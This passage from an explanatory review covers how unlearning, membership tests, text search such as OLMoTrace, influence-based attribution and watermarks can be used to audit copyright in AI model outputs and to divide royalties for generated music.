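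One reply is that some requests aren't about outputs. A person may object to a company using their data without consent, and Bogen and colleagues accept that removal alone might satisfy such a request. Another reply is to promise only suppression, as McKinney and colleagues do, saying that their method isn't designed for people who withdraw permission to use their data. Suppression is a reasonable aim for dangerous knowledge, where the goal is to keep the model from providing it, but it doesn't satisfy a legal demand for deletion.

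Bogen and colleagues also warn that comparing one model with one retrained model can mislead, because training is partly random. When models are small, researchers can compare many of them, as Georgiev and colleagues did with 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones. For a large language model, even one retraining is usually too expensive.

The objection is strongest for abilities and for characters like Spider-Man, which a model can piece together from many sources. It is much weaker for long passages. A model can produce a plausible phone number by generalizing, but not several pages of a novel that was not in its training data in any form. A developer can therefore prevent a model from reciting a stored text by finding and removing all the copies, including near-copies. Removing a skill would mean removing so much of the data that other skills would probably suffer too.

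## Using attribution to audit where outputs come from

An audit tries to establish how a model's output is connected to a particular work. It can start from the output, or from the work if its owner suspects that a developer used it, whereas unlearning starts from data that someone wants removed. People may ask for an audit to answer any of four questions, and each needs a different tool.

| Question | Tool | What the answer leaves open |
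|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this work? | Membership test | Whether the work affected a particular output |
| Does the training data contain this text? | Text search | Whether the model needed the text |
| Did this work change the output? | Training data attribution | Whether copyright protects what the model used |
| Who should be paid? | Royalty scheme based on attribution | Whether the rule for dividing the money is fair |

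### Supporting an answer and shaping it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that corroborate an output from sources that contributed to it. A corroborating source supports the claim in the output, whichever model makes it, and can come from outside the training data, such as a page published after training. A contributing source has to be in the training data, and the model would have behaved differently without it.

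Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if the model never trained on it. To find out whether the page contributed to the answer, a researcher would have to retrain the model without it. If the new model answers "at least 3,000 kilometers", the page contributed the exact figure. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the meaning is the same, although the original wording may have become much less probable. Most attribution methods measure changes in the loss, so they could count the page as influential in both cases. Worledge and colleagues recommend developing methods that compare the meaning of the original and new answers.

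They also suggest a possible test for memorization, in which a training source must match the output exactly and strongly influence it. A widely copied software licence would fail this test unless the auditor scored all the copies as a group.

### Testing whether a work was in the training data

A membership test usually relies on how well a model predicts a text, since models tend to predict their training data better than other text. The difference is often tiny. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, reports that under rigorous conditions existing tests do no better than guessing on the pretraining data of large language models. A model typically sees each text only once in pretraining, among a huge variety of other texts. The tests work much better on fine-tuning data.

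Stronger tests compare the model with reference models that the auditor trains on similar data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tried this on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The tests could succeed, but in practical settings their AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a test scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so these tests would misrank more than 30% of such pairs.

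A model's own outputs can also mislead a membership test. *MGI* (Zhao, Meintz and colleagues, 2026) paired 169 training images that an image generator had memorized with the near-copies it generated. Two membership tests had an AUC of only about 0.62 at telling the originals from the copies, while the paper's own method reached 0.975. That method passes each image through the model's autoencoder, which compresses and restores images. A generated image has already been through the autoencoder, so a second pass changes it less. Without such a check, an auditor could mistake a generated picture found online for one of the training images.

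Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, conclude that membership tests alone are not sufficient evidence in copyright disputes. They note that the ruling on training in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

### Searching the training data with OLMoTrace

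If the training data is available, an auditor can search it directly. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. For the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the answer that also appear in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence or line.
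2. Keep the passages whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favors long passages with unusual words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer as the search text.

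The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

A match proves that the words are in the training data, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the matching document caused the output or supports it. In one of their examples, the model solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10, and the line calculating that number, 210, appeared word for word in the training data. We can't tell from the match whether the model remembered the line or did the calculation.

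Finding no match doesn't prove that the model used a skill either, because small changes in wording hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than another method did. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share.

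It also matters which part of an answer matches the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its final decisions. The low share in the decisions is weak evidence that the model reached them without copying, because a decision is probably only a few words long and the tool favors long passages.

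### Unlearning the output to find its sources

Text search can't show whether a work changed an output. Serrà and colleagues, at Sony AI, developed a method for image generators that estimates this by making a model unlearn the generated image. They then check which training images the model has become worse at predicting:

1. Copy the model and continue training the copy on the original data, while raising its loss on the generated image. Stop when it predicts that image about as badly as an untrained model would.
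2. Add the same random noise to a training image for both models, and measure the original model's loss, L₁, and the altered model's loss, L₂.
3. Calculate (L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁), and average the result over 100 samples of noise.

A high score means that the training image and the output depend on much the same information in the model. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that the training image caused the output, so they tested the scores by retraining. They took 20 generated images at a time, removed the 2% of training images that ranked highest for each, and trained a new model from scratch. They then generated the 20 images again from the same noise and checked whether the images changed more than they did after removing training images at random.

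On this test, 0.5 means removing the top-ranked images had no more effect than removing random ones, and 1 is a perfect score. The method averaged 0.90 on small photographs of objects and animals, 0.84 on paintings and 0.76 on captioned photographs. DAS, the best of the influence methods tested, scored 0.79, 0.76 and 0.72 on the same three sets. On the captioned photographs, choosing the most similar-looking training images also scored 0.72.

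This test is better validation than most attribution methods receive, but each new model was trained without the top-ranked images for all 20 outputs, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing any one output's images. The images were also at most 64 pixels wide. Almost every pair of methods shared at most 35% of their top-ranked images, so two auditors who chose different methods would mostly name different sources.

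### Dividing royalties for generated music

Serrà and colleagues mention music royalties as one use for attribution. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a royalty scheme called Generative Content ID, modelled on YouTube's Content ID, which detects copyrighted music in a video and directs the video's revenue to the music's owner. A generated song may contain no existing recording, so Generative Content ID pays for influence instead. A platform would estimate how much each training piece contributed to a generated song, then multiply that by how much people played or licensed the song.

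One proposal for music royalties defines a training piece's contribution as its leave-one-out effect on the log-probability of the generated song. Log-probabilities add up from note to note, so a platform could also calculate royalties for a few bars used in an advertisement.

Deng, Jiang and colleagues estimated the contributions with TRAK and a similar method, LoGra. They tested the estimates on a model trained on 5,000 piano excerpts and another fine-tuned on 28,000 transcriptions of pop songs. Both models generate notes rather than recorded sound. The test used the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted effects and those seen after retraining. LoGra scored 0.35 for the piano music and 0.41 for the pop songs. Three measures of musical similarity scored between 0.01 and 0.07 for the pop songs.

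Influence was a much better guide than similarity, but a correlation of 0.41 still leaves many subsets in the wrong order. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores are in proportion, which matters if the platform divides money by score.

Paying by similarity would miss some useful pieces. When the researchers removed training pieces that had high influence scores but sounded little like a generated song, the retrained model predicted that song less well than it did after random removal. They also asked people to compare 20 generated pieces with training music. The training pieces with the most positive and the most negative influence scores both tended to sound more like the output than those in between. A piece can therefore resemble a generated song even though its score suggests that it made the song less likely.

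A scheme like this would also pay for general skills. A piece could earn royalties for helping the model learn a common chord progression, although nobody owns the progression. A licence could reasonably include such payments, but they would not measure infringement.

The rule for dividing royalties also matters. Deng, Jiang and colleagues simulated payments for 500 generated songs, with the royalties for each song going only to its K highest-scoring training pieces. The table shows the share of all royalties that went to the best-paid 1% of the 28,000 pieces.

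| Rule | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| In proportion to score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| In proportion to 1/rank | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

The figure for K = 1 mostly reflects the size of the simulation, though it looks like a market dominated by stars. With 500 songs and one payment per song, the 280 best-paid pieces received about 298 payments, barely more than one each.

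### Models built to be traced

Some researchers build models whose outputs are easier to trace from the start. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, change the last stage of a language model so that each prediction comes mainly from a few learned patterns, called prototypes. They write the model's final internal state z, from which it predicts the next token, as

z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

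Each p is a prototype, each a is the strength with which the text activates it, and r is what the prototypes don't explain. The largest models use at most 32 of their 16,384 prototypes for each token. Training keeps each prototype close to real examples, so a researcher can look up the passages it represents. One prototype responds to phrases such as "The Riverwalk in San" and makes "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" more likely to come next.

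The 1.6-billion-parameter version of the prototype model trained 97% as fast as an ordinary model. After training on one collection of web text, the two models' average scores on seven benchmarks were almost the same. But after training on another collection, the prototype model scored 47.3% and the ordinary one 49.7%, and the prototype model needed five times as much training data to catch up.

In a smaller model trained on children's stories, attribution through prototypes was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. Ley and colleagues checked the rankings against EK-FAC's rather than by retraining, so the speed is better established than the accuracy. The fast scores also measure a training example's effect through the prototypes but leave out its effect on the earlier layers that activate them. The researchers call for further retraining studies and for methods that trace whole documents instead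 of single tokens.

In FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, each data owner trains an expert module on their own data. The developer combines the modules and can switch any of them off. As with the diffusion ensembles, an auditor can see directly how an output changes without one owner's module. But each module makes the model larger, so the design suits a few large owners better than millions of individual authors. Switching off a newspaper's module won't remove an article that also appears in another owner's data, and it may remove skills that the model learned mainly from the newspaper.

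Watermarks are another option. *TokenTrace* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each registered concept, such as a style or an object, a secret 16-bit code. When a user's prompt names the concept, the system slightly alters both the model's representation of that word and the noise from which the image starts. A decoder can later recover the code from the image. It identified the right one of 23 art styles in 91.7% of images, compared with 52.6% for a standard measure of visual similarity.

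Accuracy fell to 81.6% when images combined four concepts. Image quality also declined as the number of registered concepts grew. The style similarity between marked and unmarked images, where 1 means the same style, fell from 0.84 with 10 concepts to 0.71 with 1,000.

In *TokenTrace at CVPR 2026*, Collomosse (2026) presents the system as a way to trace creative influences and credit creators, and notes that it is experimental and not an Adobe product. However, the code in a generated image shows which registered concept the prompt named, not which training images the model learned it from. If a user gets an artist's style by describing it instead of naming it, the image may not carry the artist's code. ProMark, an earlier Adobe system, comes closer to training data attribution because it marks the training images and trains the model to reproduce the marks.

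### Access to data and incentives to cheat

Most of these tools require access that outsiders don't have. OLMoTrace needs the complete training data, and influence methods need the model's weights as well. Deng, Jiang and colleagues argue that regulators should require access to the inside of models, because an audit of outputs alone can measure only resemblance.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual works. A newspaper might learn from the summary that a developer scraped its website, but not which articles the developer kept or how many copies of each were in the data. It would need both to interpret an attribution score.

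Once scores determine payments, rights holders also have a reason to raise their own scores. Suppose a platform divides each song's royalties equally among the ten training pieces that score highest for that song. An owner who registers ten slightly different versions of one recording could take several or even all of the ten places.

Paying in proportion to scores creates the opposite problem, because ten copies of an example can together have less influence than a single original would, as in the two-weight model. A songwriter could therefore lose money because other people had copied the song. The formula can also give high scores to unusual material that the model predicts badly, which might encourage people to submit odd recordings. Grouping all versions of a work before scoring would prevent the simplest kind of cheating, but someone would have to decide what counts as a version.

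### What to check before relying on a score

An auditor should ask for five kinds of evidence before using a score to accuse a developer or divide money:

- **Retraining.** Removing the top-ranked sources and retraining should change the output more than removing random ones. If the vendor ran this check only on a small model, it supports the method in general but not a particular score for a large model.
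- **Stability.** The results should hold across training runs. Lee and colleagues found that rankings of single blocks of text barely agreed between runs, so payments based on such rankings could go to different people each time a developer retrained the model.
- **A simple baseline.** The method should predict the effects of retraining better than a word search, or better than a similarity measure for images and music. Otherwise, the auditor could get the same information more cheaply.
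- **Groups.** The scores should cover all the copies, near-copies and adaptations of a work together. The auditor should define these groups before seeing any scores, so that nobody can choose the grouping that gives the preferred result.
- **False attributions.** The vendor should state how often the method names a source that the output did not need, as Dai and Gifford did for visual matching. Even a rate of 5% would misdirect the payments for 50,000 of every million generated songs.
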